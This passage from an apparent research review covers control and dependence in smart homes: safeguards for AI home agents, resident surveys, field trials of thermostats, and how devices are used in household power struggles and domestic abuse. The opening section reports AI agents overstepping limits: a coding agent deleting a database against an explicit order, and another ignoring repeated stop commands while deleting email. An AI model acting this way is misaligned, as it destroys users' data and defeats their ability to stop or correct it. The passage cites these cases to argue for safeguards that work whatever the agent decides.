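The most dependable safeguard is one that works whatever the agent decides. An instruction such as "never touch the heating" is weaker because the agent weighs it against other instructions. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a customer's database despite an explicit order to change nothing. Google's ban on agents unlocking doors is stronger because Google's own system enforces it. However, an agent that can never unlock the door can't let in a paramedic.

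Asking for confirmation is more flexible, but it works only if people notice what they are approving. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 people on assistants that let earlier conversations override a new instruction. In one version, the assistant wrote a letter suspending an arrangement that the instruction had said to cancel. Three-quarters of the participants sent it. Some of them may have been happy with the change, but 11 said their final intention was to cancel.

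Frequent requests for approval probably make this worse. Suppose each request takes five seconds to answer. If an agent chooses the wrong lamp once in 20 times and correcting it takes ten seconds, asking first saves at most half a second on average, so it isn't worthwhile. Suppose the agent also wrongly opens the windows of an empty house once in 1,000 times, and dealing with the consequences takes ten hours. If residents catch half of those mistakes when asked, each request saves 18 seconds on average and is worth answering. But if, after dozens of questions about lamps, they have got used to pressing "yes" without reading and catch only one mistake in ten, the saving falls to 3.6 seconds, which is less than the time it takes to answer.

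The agent should therefore ask rarely, and mainly about actions that could do serious or lasting harm. This matches the Darmstadt interviews, where people wanted the time a resident has to cancel an action to depend on the consequences of a mistake. The agent should also ask about new routines, because one approval covers every future run.

For most other actions, undoing a mistake is less trouble than being asked for permission first. A resident can turn a lamp back on or restore the temperature within seconds. But an undo command can't refreeze thawed food or recall a video clip that the agent has already sent. Residents also need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent itself. In one case that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent kept deleting a woman's email despite her repeated stop commands, and she had to run to her computer to end the program. In another, police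 had to unplug a German man's Alexa, which was playing loud music at two in the morning while he was out. In a house, a wall switch or a manual valve can also stop what the agent is doing if someone is there to use it.

Residents hardly need to look at a log until something goes wrong. It should show what triggered each action and who or what created the rule, in words that everyone in the house can follow. The sensor readings should come straight from the devices, so that an agent can't record a dead plug as "online". In the January example, a log showing that the heater had been on since four and that the windows had opened at 27 degrees would let the family find the link between the two in a minute, but only after they had come home to a cold house.

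## Surveys and observation of people in smart homes

Researchers have used surveys and home visits to learn what people think of smart homes and how they get on in them over months or years, which simulations and hour-long trials can't show. The residents they observed had smart radiators, learning thermostats or older voice assistants. None of these studies covers home agents, so their findings apply to agents only by analogy.

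### What people say they fear

*Benefits and risks of smart home technologies* (Wilson, Hargreaves and Hauxwell-Baldwin, 2017) reports an online survey of 1,025 homeowners in the United Kingdom, carried out in autumn 2015. Respondents rated statements about 12 possible risks on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". 77% agreed that smart home technologies make domestic life more dependent on technology, and 63% agreed that they make it more dependent on electricity networks. These concerns were stronger than those about privacy and data security.

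The list also included the statement that the technologies "result in a loss of control". People who knew a lot about smart homes agreed with it significantly less than people who had only a vague idea of them. But the well-informed were no less concerned than anyone else about nine of the 12 risks.

With a sample this large, chance would move the 77% by only about three points either way. The wording matters more, because respondents did not have to think of the risks themselves and tended to agree with whatever they read. For example, they agreed that smart home technology is always on, and also that it operates only when someone activates it. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the many ways a smart home can be set up, but some people probably just find it easier to agree. People can also agree that something increases dependence without fearing it, just as most people who know that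 a freezer makes a household more dependent on electricity still want one.

The survey opened by asking people for the first words that came to mind about smart homes. The number who mentioned dependence in answer would be a better guide than the 77% figure to how much it worries people.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Smart Product Breakthroughs Depend on Customer Control* describes a representative survey of 1,007 people in Western Europe, which researchers ran with a home appliance maker and a nonprofit. Respondents liked the convenience of smart products and the time they saved, but feared losing control over their data, and over their lives if they relied on the products too much. The researchers concluded that loss of control matters enough to customers to reduce both sales and satisfaction.

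That conclusion may be right, but other obstacles could matter more. Wilson and colleagues cite market research by GfK in which price was the biggest barrier to buying, followed by lack of awareness and privacy concerns. People also buy things they have doubts about. According to Citizens Advice's *Current consumer attitudes to smart home technology*, most British consumers think the risks of smart home technology outweigh its benefits, even though they may own some of it.

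### How much people want technology to decide

An Australian study asked people what they wanted technology to do for them, which is closer to a choice they might face. The researchers write in The Conversation that they interviewed 116 people in 45 households, then surveyed 1,345 households about how they would like to manage their electricity. They sorted the answers into three roles.

| Role | What the technology does | Households that preferred it |
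|---|---|---|
| Intern | Provides information but makes no decisions | 22–35% |
| Assistant | Provides information and helps the household decide or control appliances | 41–51% |
| Manager | Analyses the information and decides by itself | 22–24% |

No more than about a quarter of households preferred to let the technology decide. Fewer than 5% of interviewees wanted no technology at all. People in all three groups said they were short of time. Some therefore wanted to hand the whole job over, while others didn't want to waste time fiddling with gadgets.

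The results may not apply outside electricity management, where a wrong decision usually costs a little money. In the Darmstadt experiment, the same people wanted more automation during a gas leak than in everyday life. A home agent also doesn't have just one role, because it can report the price of electricity, suggest running the dishwasher later and then start it without asking.

Surveys like this treat control as a question of who operates the devices. *Learning to live in a smart home* (Hargreaves, Wilson and Hauxwell-Baldwin, 2017) draws on a 2006 study of families by Davidoff and colleagues, who took a broader view and argued that families want more control over their hectic lives. Household routines regularly break down, and people improvise and compromise to get through the day, so a parent with full control of the thermostat could still feel little control over how the day goes.

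Some chores also have a purpose that automation would defeat. If a house turns off the lights by itself, parents have fewer chances to teach their children not to waste electricity.

### A thermostat that learned from a guest

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had bought the first version of the Nest thermostat. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when they came and went, how they adjusted the thermostat and what they thought of it. By the end of the study, most had owned the Nest for between one and nine months.

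Most participants were happy with the Nest thermostat, largely because it was pleasant to use and they could control it from a phone. One woman had found her previous thermostat so confusing that when she was cold she put on a sweatshirt, even in summer, instead of raising the temperature. She found the Nest easy to adjust, so the more complicated machine gave her more control over her home.

The features that were supposed to make the thermostat intelligent were less successful. One man said in February 2012 that his Nest worked well and seemed to understand what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of removing it. He had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter when she visited, and he complained that the thermostat then assumed he wanted this every day. He called it "too controlling and not enough adaptive to our immediate needs".

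The thermostat could detect that someone had changed the temperature but not why. Other participants were also frustrated that it didn't distinguish between a habit and a temporary change. They struggled to work out what it was learning and how it used that information. Some worked around its shortcomings. Many had bought it to save energy but weren't sure whether it was doing so.

Nine of the 19 people who were mainly in charge of the thermostats worked as software designers or developers, so a lack of technical knowledge can't be the main reason for the confusion. The thermostat didn't show enough about how it made decisions. A home agent might have handled the daughter's visit better, because her father could have told it when she was leaving, but only if he had realised that the agent needed this information.

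### A year with smart radiators

The longest of these studies followed households in Loughborough, England, that volunteered to try smart home equipment. Researchers installed motorised radiator valves, motion detectors, sensors on doors and windows, and plugs that residents could control remotely. Most homes also got Hive, a system for controlling the boiler from a phone. Hargreaves and colleagues interviewed ten of the households before the installation. They interviewed nine of them again within two months of it, and all ten after six to nine months.

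People used fewer functions over time, even as they learned how the equipment worked. Two households went back to controlling everything by hand. Most checked the door and window sensors less often and stopped using timers to switch lights on and off while away. Several kept using heating schedules for individual rooms and occasionally adjusted them. One man said the equipment had complicated the family's life, because they used to set the heating and leave it alone for six months.

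By the end, three households found the equipment useful and convenient, five used it irregularly and often had a low opinion of it, and two had rejected it. Ten homes are too few to give a reliable success rate. Even if they had been a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The three satisfied households had also shown little interest in the more advanced functions and used only what suited them, so abandoning features is not always a sign of failure.

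One of the satisfied residents gave the most direct evidence of dependence. She was sceptical at first, but then started using Hive on her phone and checked it almost every day. When it developed a minor fault, the family felt lost. "We didn't realize how dependent on it we were," she said.

In the households that rejected the equipment, residents complained that it overrode their choices. One woman said the computer would override what she wanted in a room, but her husband may sometimes have been the cause. On one occasion, she changed a setting by hand and he then changed it online, neither knowing what the other was doing.

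Oliveira, Mitchell and May (2019), in *Smart home technology*, studied 19 households from the same trial. They compared what people expected at installation with what those people reported about a year later, when the households had to decide which devices to keep.

| What people hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Better control of the temperature in each room | 15 households said they had it |
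| More comfort and convenience | 13 households found some tasks easier |
| Control of the heating from elsewhere | 6 households were pleased with it, 7 saw no need for it and 3 had no smartphone |
| Remote control of lights | 17 households couldn't do it |
| Lower energy use | 7 people believed they had saved energy, but most households couldn't tell |

The equipment was most useful to people with irregular schedules or large houses. A woman who worked changing shifts liked being able to turn the heating off from her phone when she was out. A retired couple with a fixed routine needed only simple heating settings, as did a family of four whose three-bedroom house had no empty rooms to leave unheated.

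Fourteen households found the equipment hard to understand. A professional software developer spent two or three weeks getting a motion detector to turn on the radiators in his living room, and he doubted that anyone who wasn't a programmer would bother. In five homes, the display that showed the household's electricity use had to be near the internet router, so it ended up behind a cabinet or under the stairs, where it was hard to see.

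Alerts also caused confusion. One couple on holiday received an email saying that their smoke alarm had gone off. They phoned the fire brigade to ask whether their house had burned down, and later found that the alarm's battery had run out.

The two articles about Loughborough describe the woman in house 11, who was 71 and lived alone, quite differently. Hargreaves and colleagues list her among those who rejected the equipment, because it overrode her judgement. In the interviews by Oliveira and colleagues, she says she came to appreciate it for adjusting a radiator in the back bedroom, where she previously had to lie on her stomach with a torch to read the valve. She may have changed her mind between the interviews. Or perhaps she never liked the automation but was glad of the remote control, in which case calling her a user or a non-user leaves out which functions she valued.

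Hargreaves and colleagues acknowledge that some households may have kept using the equipment only because they were taking part in research. The research team's 17 visits to deal with major problems, a service ordinary customers don't get, may also have prolonged use. On the other hand, people who have paid for a device may try harder to make it work than people who got it through a trial.

### Many devices but few routines

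Similar difficulties appeared in homes where people had chosen and paid for the technology themselves. For *Home Automation in the Wild* (2011), Brush, Lee and colleagues visited 14 households with long experience of home automation. They identified four obstacles to wider use: cost, inflexibility, difficulty managing the systems and difficulty securing them. Mennicken, Vermeulen and Huang (2014) reviewed the research on smart homes and concluded that living in them had so far added a lot of complexity for limited benefit.

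Devices have become cheaper and easier to install since then, but many owners still automate very little. In *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 people who each had at least four smart devices, and interviewed eight of them between September 2023 and March 2024. About half of the 43 controlled devices by voice, but only a third used routines. Someone who tells a speaker to turn off a lamp still decides when it goes off, so the speaker works as a remote control. The sample is too small to show how common this is among all owners.

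People with more devices made more use of hubs and apps that control everything from one place, but they also had to adapt to these systems. One person with nearly 50 devices found it hard to remember their names, which matters when a spoken command has to include the name. Another had to relearn where the app kept its settings for routines. This person had stopped relying on routines except in the room where the family's animals lived.

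When central control failed or lacked a function, people used the device maker's app or operated the device by hand. Ordinary switches were therefore still part of running the house, not just for emergencies. If a maker removed the switch because most commands come through an app, people would lose a control they use when the app doesn't work.

Four of the eight interviewees were reluctant to buy devices that would take much effort to add to their existing ones. Some avoided anything that needed another app, and one would buy from only two brands. They had become somewhat dependent on particular companies, even though they could still work their lamps by hand. If one of those companies raised its prices, switching would mean new apps and possibly new devices.

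### Where surveys and observation disagree

Surveys suggest that many people expect smart homes to make them dependent. Most of the residents whom researchers observed instead found the technology too much trouble to use, and people rarely come to depend on functions they have given up on. The residents who did become dependent relied on fairly simple functions, such as checking the heating from a phone.

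The survey respondents may still be right about the future. Until now, awkward software has discouraged people from using smart homes enough to depend on them. The IoTGPT study suggests that home agents could remove that obstacle. People who stopped using automatic lights and motion detectors because setup was tedious might start again if an agent handled it. They would get more out of their homes, but would also lose more when the agent failed.

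Surveys and observation also differ on how much control people seem to want. In the British survey, at least 80% agreed that smart home technology should be easy to control and to override. The Loughborough households had a huge range of controls but didn't use most of them. These findings are compatible if people want to be able to step in when something is wrong but don't want to manage the house every day. The woman who could finally adjust her thermostat needed one control that she understood. Adding more settings to an app may therefore do little to make people feel in charge.

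Surveys are particularly bad at detecting dependence that people haven't noticed. The Loughborough woman who checked her heating almost daily didn't realise that her family depended on the app until it stopped working. If she had answered a survey the day before, she might well have said that they could manage without it.

The Loughborough trial can't show whether people's fears came true. Before the installation, Wilson and colleagues gave 45 members of the households nearly the same questionnaire as in the national survey, but they left out the questions about risk to avoid worrying people who were about to receive the equipment. As a result, there is no record of whether the people who later felt overruled had expected it, or whether those who worried most about dependence were the ones who gave up.

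### The people missing from the studies

Most of the evidence comes from people who were interested in the technology from the start. In the British survey, the people who knew most about smart homes were younger and richer than the sample as a whole, and 62% of them were men, compared with 49% of all respondents. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the Nest thermostats, 18 were men, and Yang and Newman had difficulty finding more women. Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues studied 31 Australian households of early adopters for *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home*. They note that fewer people than expected, especially women, had taken up the technology.

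Early adopters tend to be better than most people at fixing the equipment, and some enjoy it. The studies therefore probably underestimate how much trouble an AI-run home would give other people and how badly they would cope if it failed. But early adopters also buy products before the makers have corrected the worst faults, and they attempt complicated things that most people would never try, which biases the studies in the other direction. Someone who moves into a home with a well-tested system may have fewer problems than the Loughborough volunteers did.

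The British survey covered only homeowners and excluded the 11% who said they had "no idea" what smart home technologies were. It therefore has no data on tenants, who may not be able to refuse the equipment as homeowners can. If a landlord has already installed a smart lock or thermostat, a tenant who fears dependence may have to live with it or move. Other members of a household often have little choice either, but in 15 of the 19 Nest households, the researchers interviewed only the person in charge of the thermostat.

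People who have given up on a device are also hard to find. Yang and Newman recruited some of their participants by contacting people who had posted online about their Nest thermostat, and only one of the 19 households had stopped using theirs. Someone who has stopped using a thermostat is less likely to post about it, or to answer a request for users, than someone who still enjoys it. Studies of current owners are therefore likely to miss many of the people who found the technology most frustrating.

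## Who holds control inside the household

Control in a smart home is often unequal, even when the residents get on well and nobody planned it. Most interviews in the Nest study left out everyone except the person in charge of the thermostat.

### How one resident ends up in charge

The inequality usually starts with installation. Suppose a man buys a smart lock for the flat he shares with his girlfriend. To set it up, he creates an account with his own email address. The account lets him choose who else can open the door, and it shows him when people come and go. His girlfriend gets a code that opens the door, but she can't see the history, let in a friend remotely or check who else has access. When they later buy a camera and a thermostat, he sets those up too, because he already has the app and knows how it works.

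*We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) calls people who add functions to a smart home "pilot users" and the others "passenger users". It concludes from an online survey and one-hour interviews that this split is common in shared homes. The homes reflected the pilots' values, which made it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives.

Software can make the split in control hard to undo. *When Smart Technologies Enter Household Practices* (Aagaard, 2022) reports on visits to 15 Danish households in autumn 2020. One man, John, complained that Google's assistant allowed only one owner per home, and he was the owner. His wife, Connie, couldn't configure the devices. As a joke, he had programmed the assistant to call him "Lord and Master". More recently, Zaidi and colleagues heard from one person whose wife couldn't change routines added in one maker's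 app.

*A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022) summarises a study by Geeng and Roesner, who found that smart homes tend to mirror the existing balance of power in a household, such as that between parents and children. A connected device can also extend that power. Someone with the app can turn down the thermostat from another city, which an ordinary thermostat doesn't allow.

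### Living with someone else's system

In another of Aagaard's couples, Erik bought a Google speaker while Nadia was away for the weekend. When she wanted different lighting or no music, she asked him, although she could have given the speaker the same instruction by adding the word "Google". Erik said, "What I started up, I get to control myself."

A home agent that understands ordinary speech might not change much for Nadia, because the commands were already easy. She found the speaker silly and thought of it as Erik's. She depended on him more than on the machine, and if he moved out, she might be left with equipment that she had never learned to run and that was controlled through his account.

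Installers can lose control too. Oliver fitted bathroom lights that came on when someone walked in, but his partner Anna found them too slow and kept using the wall switch, which disabled the automatic lights until he turned the switch back on. In another household, Martin's partner Tina disliked talking to the speaker, so he put a button on the dining table that let her control the music without disabling anything else.

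The women in these homes did have a say in what their households bought. Some couples spoke of the "wife acceptance factor", meaning how likely a woman was to put up with a new device. This depended mostly on the device's looks, such as whether a router had too many aerials. But a veto over a purchase doesn't give someone access to the settings, and it doesn't always work. Markus expected his partner to refuse a large illuminated bathroom mirror, so he bought it without asking and presented it as a gift.

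Several women said they had come to appreciate the devices but wouldn't install them if they lived alone, which suggests they didn't feel very dependent on them. Susanne, however, checked the front door lock on her phone every night and said this kind of comfort would be hard to give up.

Aagaard found nine of the 15 households through Facebook groups for smart home enthusiasts, where only men replied, so the study can't show how often men are in charge. Kraemer, Chalhoub and colleagues (2023), in *It becomes more of an abstract idea, this privacy*, found a more mixed pattern when they gave devices to families in a small British city and followed them for about six months. In four households, women led the setup of the voice assistants while men concentrated on setting up security, lights and thermostats, so a home can have more than one installer.

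### Digital housekeeping

Running a smart home includes choosing, setting up, updating and fixing devices, work that researchers call "digital housekeeping". *The rise of digital housekeeping* (2024), an article from Oslo Metropolitan University, describes a Norwegian study that focused on residents who hadn't brought the technology into the home. Some were older people whose adult children had given them the devices, and such gifts can bring work that the recipients never asked for.

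In the 31 Australian households that Strengers and colleagues studied, men did most of the digital housekeeping. One man, Gabriel, said his smart home hobby took up to 12 hours a week, but one enthusiast's estimate is weak evidence about the average household. Aagaard's study was too small to show how much time men and women spent on digital and ordinary housework, and she calls for research that measures it.

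Men's greater interest and technical experience are an obvious explanation for the split. In *Putting the gender back in digital housekeeping*, Rode and Shenan Poole (2018) argue that people's sense of themselves as men or women also affects whether and how they use technology at home. Some other evidence fits this. Tina said she would like to set up the devices herself, "but it ends up being Martin", and some Australian women found the online support forums unappealing because men dominated them.

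A survey in *Further Exploring Communal Technology Use in Smart Homes* (2020) also suggests that many people in the passenger role are willing to do more. Respondents judged that 25.7% of the other people in their homes were equally able and willing to set up a connected system, and that another 38.5% were willing but needed help. Most of these people were women. The figures are respondents' opinions of the people they live with, who might have answered differently for themselves.

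Digital housekeeping can leave the installer with less time for other chores. Johnno, one of the Australians, spent a lot of time on his devices and less on the rest of the housework. Most people in the Danish study said the division of work hadn't changed, but many of the men said they spent more time on digital housekeeping than before, and perhaps less on other tasks.

Adam was one of the exceptions. He took over watering the plants from his wife, Cecilie, after installing sensors that alerted him when they needed water. He also enjoyed running the robot vacuum cleaner and lawnmower. Automation had moved some traditional housework to him, partly because he liked the gadgets.

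Whether a device helps a particular resident therefore depends on how everyone in the household spends their time. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner saves a woman two hours of cleaning a week, while her partner spends five hours looking after the household's devices. If he would otherwise have spent those hours watching television, she gains two hours. If he would have spent three of them cooking and tidying, and she now does that work, she loses an hour a week.

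### When a partner uses the home to control someone

Unequal access is mostly an inconvenience between people who trust each other, but it is much more serious when one partner wants to control the other. Brown, Harkin and Tanczer (2025) report in *Safeguarding the "Internet of Things" for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence* that abusers have used connected devices to monitor, harass and intimidate people, and to make them doubt their own memory or perception (gaslighting).

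A smart home is well suited to gaslighting because things in it often change without anyone touching them. Someone who uses the app to make the bedroom cold can blame the software. They keep this control after moving out if their account still works.

The best figures come from University College London, where researchers have studied gender and connected devices since 2018. The Mayor of London's *Tech-enabled violence against women and girls is a global emergency* (2026) summarises their analysis of 1,525 referrals made between April 2019 and September 2023 to the technology abuse team at Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity. Monitoring or controlling behaviour appeared in 48.69% of referrals, and harassment in 30.97%.

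The researchers also grouped survivors by their circumstances. The table shows which technologies were most often involved in the abuse of the largest group.

| Technology | Share |
|---|---|
| Mobile phones, calls and messages | 53.95% |
| Social media | 11.39% |
| Location tracking | 10.08% |
| Economic systems | 4.38% |
| Security devices | 3.58% |

Phones were involved in the abuse about 15 times as often as security devices, the category closest to home technology. But almost everyone has a phone, and far fewer people have a connected camera or lock. If, hypothetically, 95% of these survivors had a phone and 10% had a connected security device, about 57% of phone owners and 36% of security device owners would have experienced abuse involving that device. A device can therefore be uncommon in the statistics and still be risky for the people who live with it.

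Nearly 99% of these survivors experienced psychological abuse as well as abuse through technology, and 70% experienced physical abuse. Removing a camera may therefore end one form of surveillance without making the person safe.

Home devices may also be involved in abuse cases that the statistics put in other categories. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) describes a German survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services. They estimated that about half of the women who had come to them in the previous four weeks had faced abuse involving technology. The abuser most often signed in to the woman's accounts, used her phone or linked her messaging app to his own computer. If an account also controls her speakers and cameras, someone who signs in to it may get access to those devices too.

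### Why nobody knows how common it is

Estimates of technology abuse vary widely. Privacy International's *Tech Assisted Abuse* puts it at around 85% of British survivors of domestic abuse, compared with about half in the German survey. The two figures aren't comparable, because they cover different people and may define abuse differently, and neither is specific to home devices. UCL researchers found that 67.2% of the experts they consulted around the world knew of no tool for measuring technology abuse.

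Counts from support services include only people who reach them, and many others probably never ask for help. In the largest Refuge group, only 5.20% had sought support for technology abuse before, and 92.16% didn't know what kind of support they needed. Referrals to Refuge's specialist team roughly tripled between 2018 and 2024, then rose by another 62% in the first nine months of 2025 compared with the same period a year earlier. Abuse may have increased, but more people may also have learned to recognise it or heard of the team, which Refuge set up only in 2017.

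The German estimates could be too high, because professionals with a special interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer. They could also be too low, because others may not have noticed that technology was involved. The report on the survey concludes that the figures probably understate the problem.

Some people use home devices to abuse others, but there is no reliable estimate of how many smart homes this happens in. Studies of ordinary smart homes are unlikely to provide one. Strengers and colleagues interviewed household members together where possible, and a frightened person is unlikely to describe abuse in front of the abuser. They based their warning about domestic violence on other research and on the control that installers had, not on any case in the 31 homes. *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018), a study of eight households, acknowledges that its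 interviews may have missed some privacy needs between household members.

### Children, guests, tenants and domestic workers

Some people live or work in a smart home without any say in its setup. David, one of the Australian fathers, used cameras while he was out to check whether his children were doing their homework. His motives may have been kind, but the children couldn't object because they didn't know he was watching. Children also have less chance than adults to change the system, although *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of Taiwanese families, cites research in which children influenced how a household used energy when they had responsibility and access.

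A guest who dislikes a camera can leave more easily than a tenant or domestic worker. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) describes how landlords can monitor a property remotely through camera footage or smart speaker transcripts.

*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) reports on domestic workers in the United Kingdom who encountered smart devices in their employers' homes and their own. At home, many managed the devices and used the settings to protect relatives and visitors. One, however, lived with a father who alone had administrator permissions. The same worker, with the same technical skill, may therefore have a lot of control in one house and almost none in another.

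### Devices that protect people

Shared devices can also give vulnerable people more control. Rachel, who took part in the Australian study, had a disability that made small tasks exhausting. She could use her phone to see who was at the door and let them in. She hoped more technology would reduce her need for home carers and make her feel "less invaded". Another participant, Kirra, had children with special needs. Her home had a shower that they couldn't turn on by themselves and a system to prevent flooding.

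In the Danish study, John programmed a small cube for Connie, who had painful joints and a poor memory. When she shook it at bedtime, it locked the front door, turned off the kitchen lights and closed the blind. Although John controlled more of the system, the cube gave Connie more control over her evening than she would have had without it. For *You, Me, and IoT* (2022), Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues interviewed 13 people and surveyed 508 in shared American homes. They found that connected devices could make people feel less of a burden on others, but that using the devices for monitoring could cause mistrust.

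These examples are a good reason not to treat every shared camera or lock as a threat. But Rachel was unusual in the Australian study as a woman who did her own digital housekeeping. A device protects someone much more reliably if they control its account. Tanczer, one of the UCL researchers, notes in the Plutopia News Network interview *Leonie Tanczer* that police give out doorbell cameras for protection. If a controlling man runs the account, the same camera shows him when his partner leaves and who visits.

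### Sharing access and taking it away

Many products offer different levels of access, but families may not use them. In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) tested a design for shared control in people's own homes. According to Apthorpe and colleagues, users wanted limits on who could change settings or operate devices in private rooms, but trust, respect and convenience made them less likely to use such controls. Kraemer and colleagues found that fixed permissions didn't suit the families they followed, whose roles emerged through everyday use. Many couples won't set up a fair arrangement themselves, so it has to be the default.

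Giving every adult an equal account leaves open who can remove whom, though it seems the obvious default. The table compares how three designs handle a couple's separation when the partner who installed the system moves out.

| Design | While they live together | After the installer moves out |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | The owner controls the settings and permissions | The owner may still control the home |
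| Equal accounts, and either can remove the other | Both can change the settings | Whoever acts first shuts the other out |
| Equal accounts, and neither can remove the other | Both can change the settings | The person who left keeps access |

None of these designs protects the remaining partner reliably. A better rule would let an adult who is physically in the home cancel all remote access, perhaps by holding down a button on the hub. The partner who left couldn't stop this from a distance. However, an abuser who still lived there could use the same button, so the rule would help mainly after a separation. The system should also save a copy of its records before it cancels access, because they might be the only evidence of what happened.

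Cutting off an abuser's access quickly isn't always safe, because they may notice at once and retaliate. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* advises people to review their lists of signed-in devices and plan for their safety before changing anything. People also need practical help. UCL found that securing accounts was the most common helpful intervention in the largest Refuge group, at 23.36%.

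Visible signs of remote control would help in ordinary homes as well. If a thermostat displayed "Set to 15 degrees from Sam's phone at 21:14", a resident would know that a fault hadn't caused the cold bedroom. Such a message would also have helped the couple in Loughborough who unknowingly changed each other's heating settings. The display should report remote commands without recording residents' movements, because a log that showed both partners every time the front door opened would give a controlling partner another way to watch the other.

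The law can act against the person as well as the device. Tech Times UK's *Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington State upheld a five-year protection order against a man whose former wife alleged that he had monitored her in person and through Alexa, her email and her finances. *DAPOs are a go*, published by Coercive control and the law, reports that Domestic Abuse Protection Orders are now available throughout England and Wales.

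A court order can forbid someone to use an account, but it doesn't disconnect the account. If he breaks the order, the proof may be in a log that only he can open, and the police may not look for it. In UCL research with Australian and British support services, providers felt that police didn't recognise technology abuse as part of coercive control and had too little training and time to deal with it. *What is tech abuse and how can we tackle it?* (Janickyj, Koukopoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls for clearer responsibility among the organisations involved. For home devices, this could mean requiring the manufacturer to preserve the log and end the person's access as soon as it receives the court order.

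## Field trials of thermostats and of technology for older people

Interviews and home visits can't show what people would have done without their smart devices. Someone who buys a smart thermostat may already be trying to cut their energy bill and might have used less heating that winter anyway. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) criticise a study by Nest for this reason in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*. Nest studied people in an energy-monitoring programme, comparing early buyers of its thermostat with people who didn't have one. The two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their bills as much as the thermostat did.

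Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing at random which households get the device. With enough households, the two groups will be similar in almost everything else, including things nobody measured, such as how much people mind the cold. Any later difference between them comes from either the device or chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. They have done this on a large scale mainly with thermostats and with alarms and sensors for older or disabled people.

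### A thermostat that didn't cut energy use

Brandon and colleagues studied 1,385 California households that volunteered in 2012 and early 2013, after recruiters approached people in places such as shopping centres and festivals. The researchers offered about half of them a free Honeywell smart thermostat, installed by a professional. The others kept the thermostat they had. Residents could program a timetable on the new thermostat and change the temperature from a phone. It also compared their settings with those of similar households, to encourage them to save energy. The utility's meters recorded hourly electricity use and daily gas use over 18 months.

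About 27% of the households that were offered the thermostat didn't get it, because they declined or the installation failed. Comparing the control group with only the households that accepted would have brought back self-selection, so the researchers compared all the households that were offered the thermostat with all those that weren't. They then scaled up the difference to allow for the missing installations.

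The table compares the measured changes in households that got the thermostat with the savings that engineers had predicted for similar homes. The ranges, based on the paper's standard errors, show how far chance could plausibly have moved each result.

| | Engineers' prediction | Measured change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −1.3% | −0.1% | −3.9% to +3.7% |
| Gas | −4.0% | +1.7% | −2.2% to +5.6% |

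The gas result is good evidence against the prediction, because a 4% saving lies outside the range. The electricity result is much weaker evidence. Brandon and colleagues write that one version of their analysis rules out the predicted saving, but the standard error they report for it is too large to do so. The trial was not precise enough to distinguish a 1.3% saving in electricity from none.

The thermostats may have helped on 18 days when the utility asked customers to use less electricity. Households with the new thermostat used 4.0% less on those days than they otherwise would have. But the researchers examined many subsets of hours and days, so a few were likely to show an effect by chance. The thermostats made no significant difference during similar alerts from the state's grid operator.

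To find out why the savings were missing, the researchers analysed a log of nearly four million events from 372 of the homes. Almost all of these households programmed a timetable, most of them on the day of installation. The temperatures they chose roughly matched the US government's energy-saving advice of 20 degrees for heating and nearly 26 for cooling. But they overrode the timetable an average of 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. The phone app made this easy, since someone who felt cold could turn up the heating without getting out of bed.

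Brandon and colleagues conclude that the overrides cancelled the savings. Households that programmed economical timetables used 8% to 19% less gas than the control group, which fits that explanation. But these households chose their own settings and may have been more careful with energy before the trial, and the researchers warn against treating the comparison as proof of cause.

They also had no record of how often the control group adjusted its old thermostats. People turn up ordinary thermostats when they are cold, too. The 1.7 overrides a day therefore show that residents didn't leave the temperature to the timetable, but not that the new thermostat made them intervene more often. The engineers had assumed that residents would follow an energy-saving timetable exactly. People worried about losing control of the home can be reassured that residents overrode it.

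### Letting electricity prices change the temperature

Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied a more automated feature. Electricity prices for most Ontario households vary by time of day, and on summer weekdays they are highest from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. Ecobee, a Canadian thermostat maker, introduced software called Eco+ that can cool a house slightly before those hours and then let it get warmer than usual during them. Residents choose how far it may go on a scale from 1, which turns this feature off, to 5. The default is 4.

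The trial covered 2,133 households that had owned an Ecobee thermostat for at least a year. In August 2019 Ecobee invited 1,319 of them, chosen at random, to turn on Eco+. The households didn't know they were part of an experiment, so they had no reason to change their behavior for the researchers.

Only 367 of the invited households ended up with the price feature running. Across all the invited households, air conditioners ran 1.73 minutes less in each expensive hour than in the control group. Because the invitation raised the share of households using the feature by only about 24 percentage points over the period, the effect in those households must have been about four times as large:

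1.73 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 7.2 minutes per hour

The researchers' more exact figure is a cut of 7.3 minutes, compared with 8.25 minutes of running time in the control group. That is a cut of 88%, though given the margin of error it could be as small as 60%. The figure is also right only if the invitation affected air conditioning solely through the price feature. Another 701 invited households had Eco+ without the price feature, and Eco+ has other energy-saving functions. If those functions also saved some electricity, the true effect of the price feature is smaller.

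Most people lost little comfort. The feature raised the target temperature by an average of 0.9 degrees during the expensive hours, but the gap between the actual temperature and the one residents preferred grew by a little over 0.1 degrees. That average includes empty houses, which count as perfectly comfortable. Among the third of households who were at home most, the gap grew by roughly 0.2 to 0.6 degrees. The feature saved between 22 and 29 Canadian cents a day. A retired person would therefore put up with more heat than an office worker for about the same small saving.

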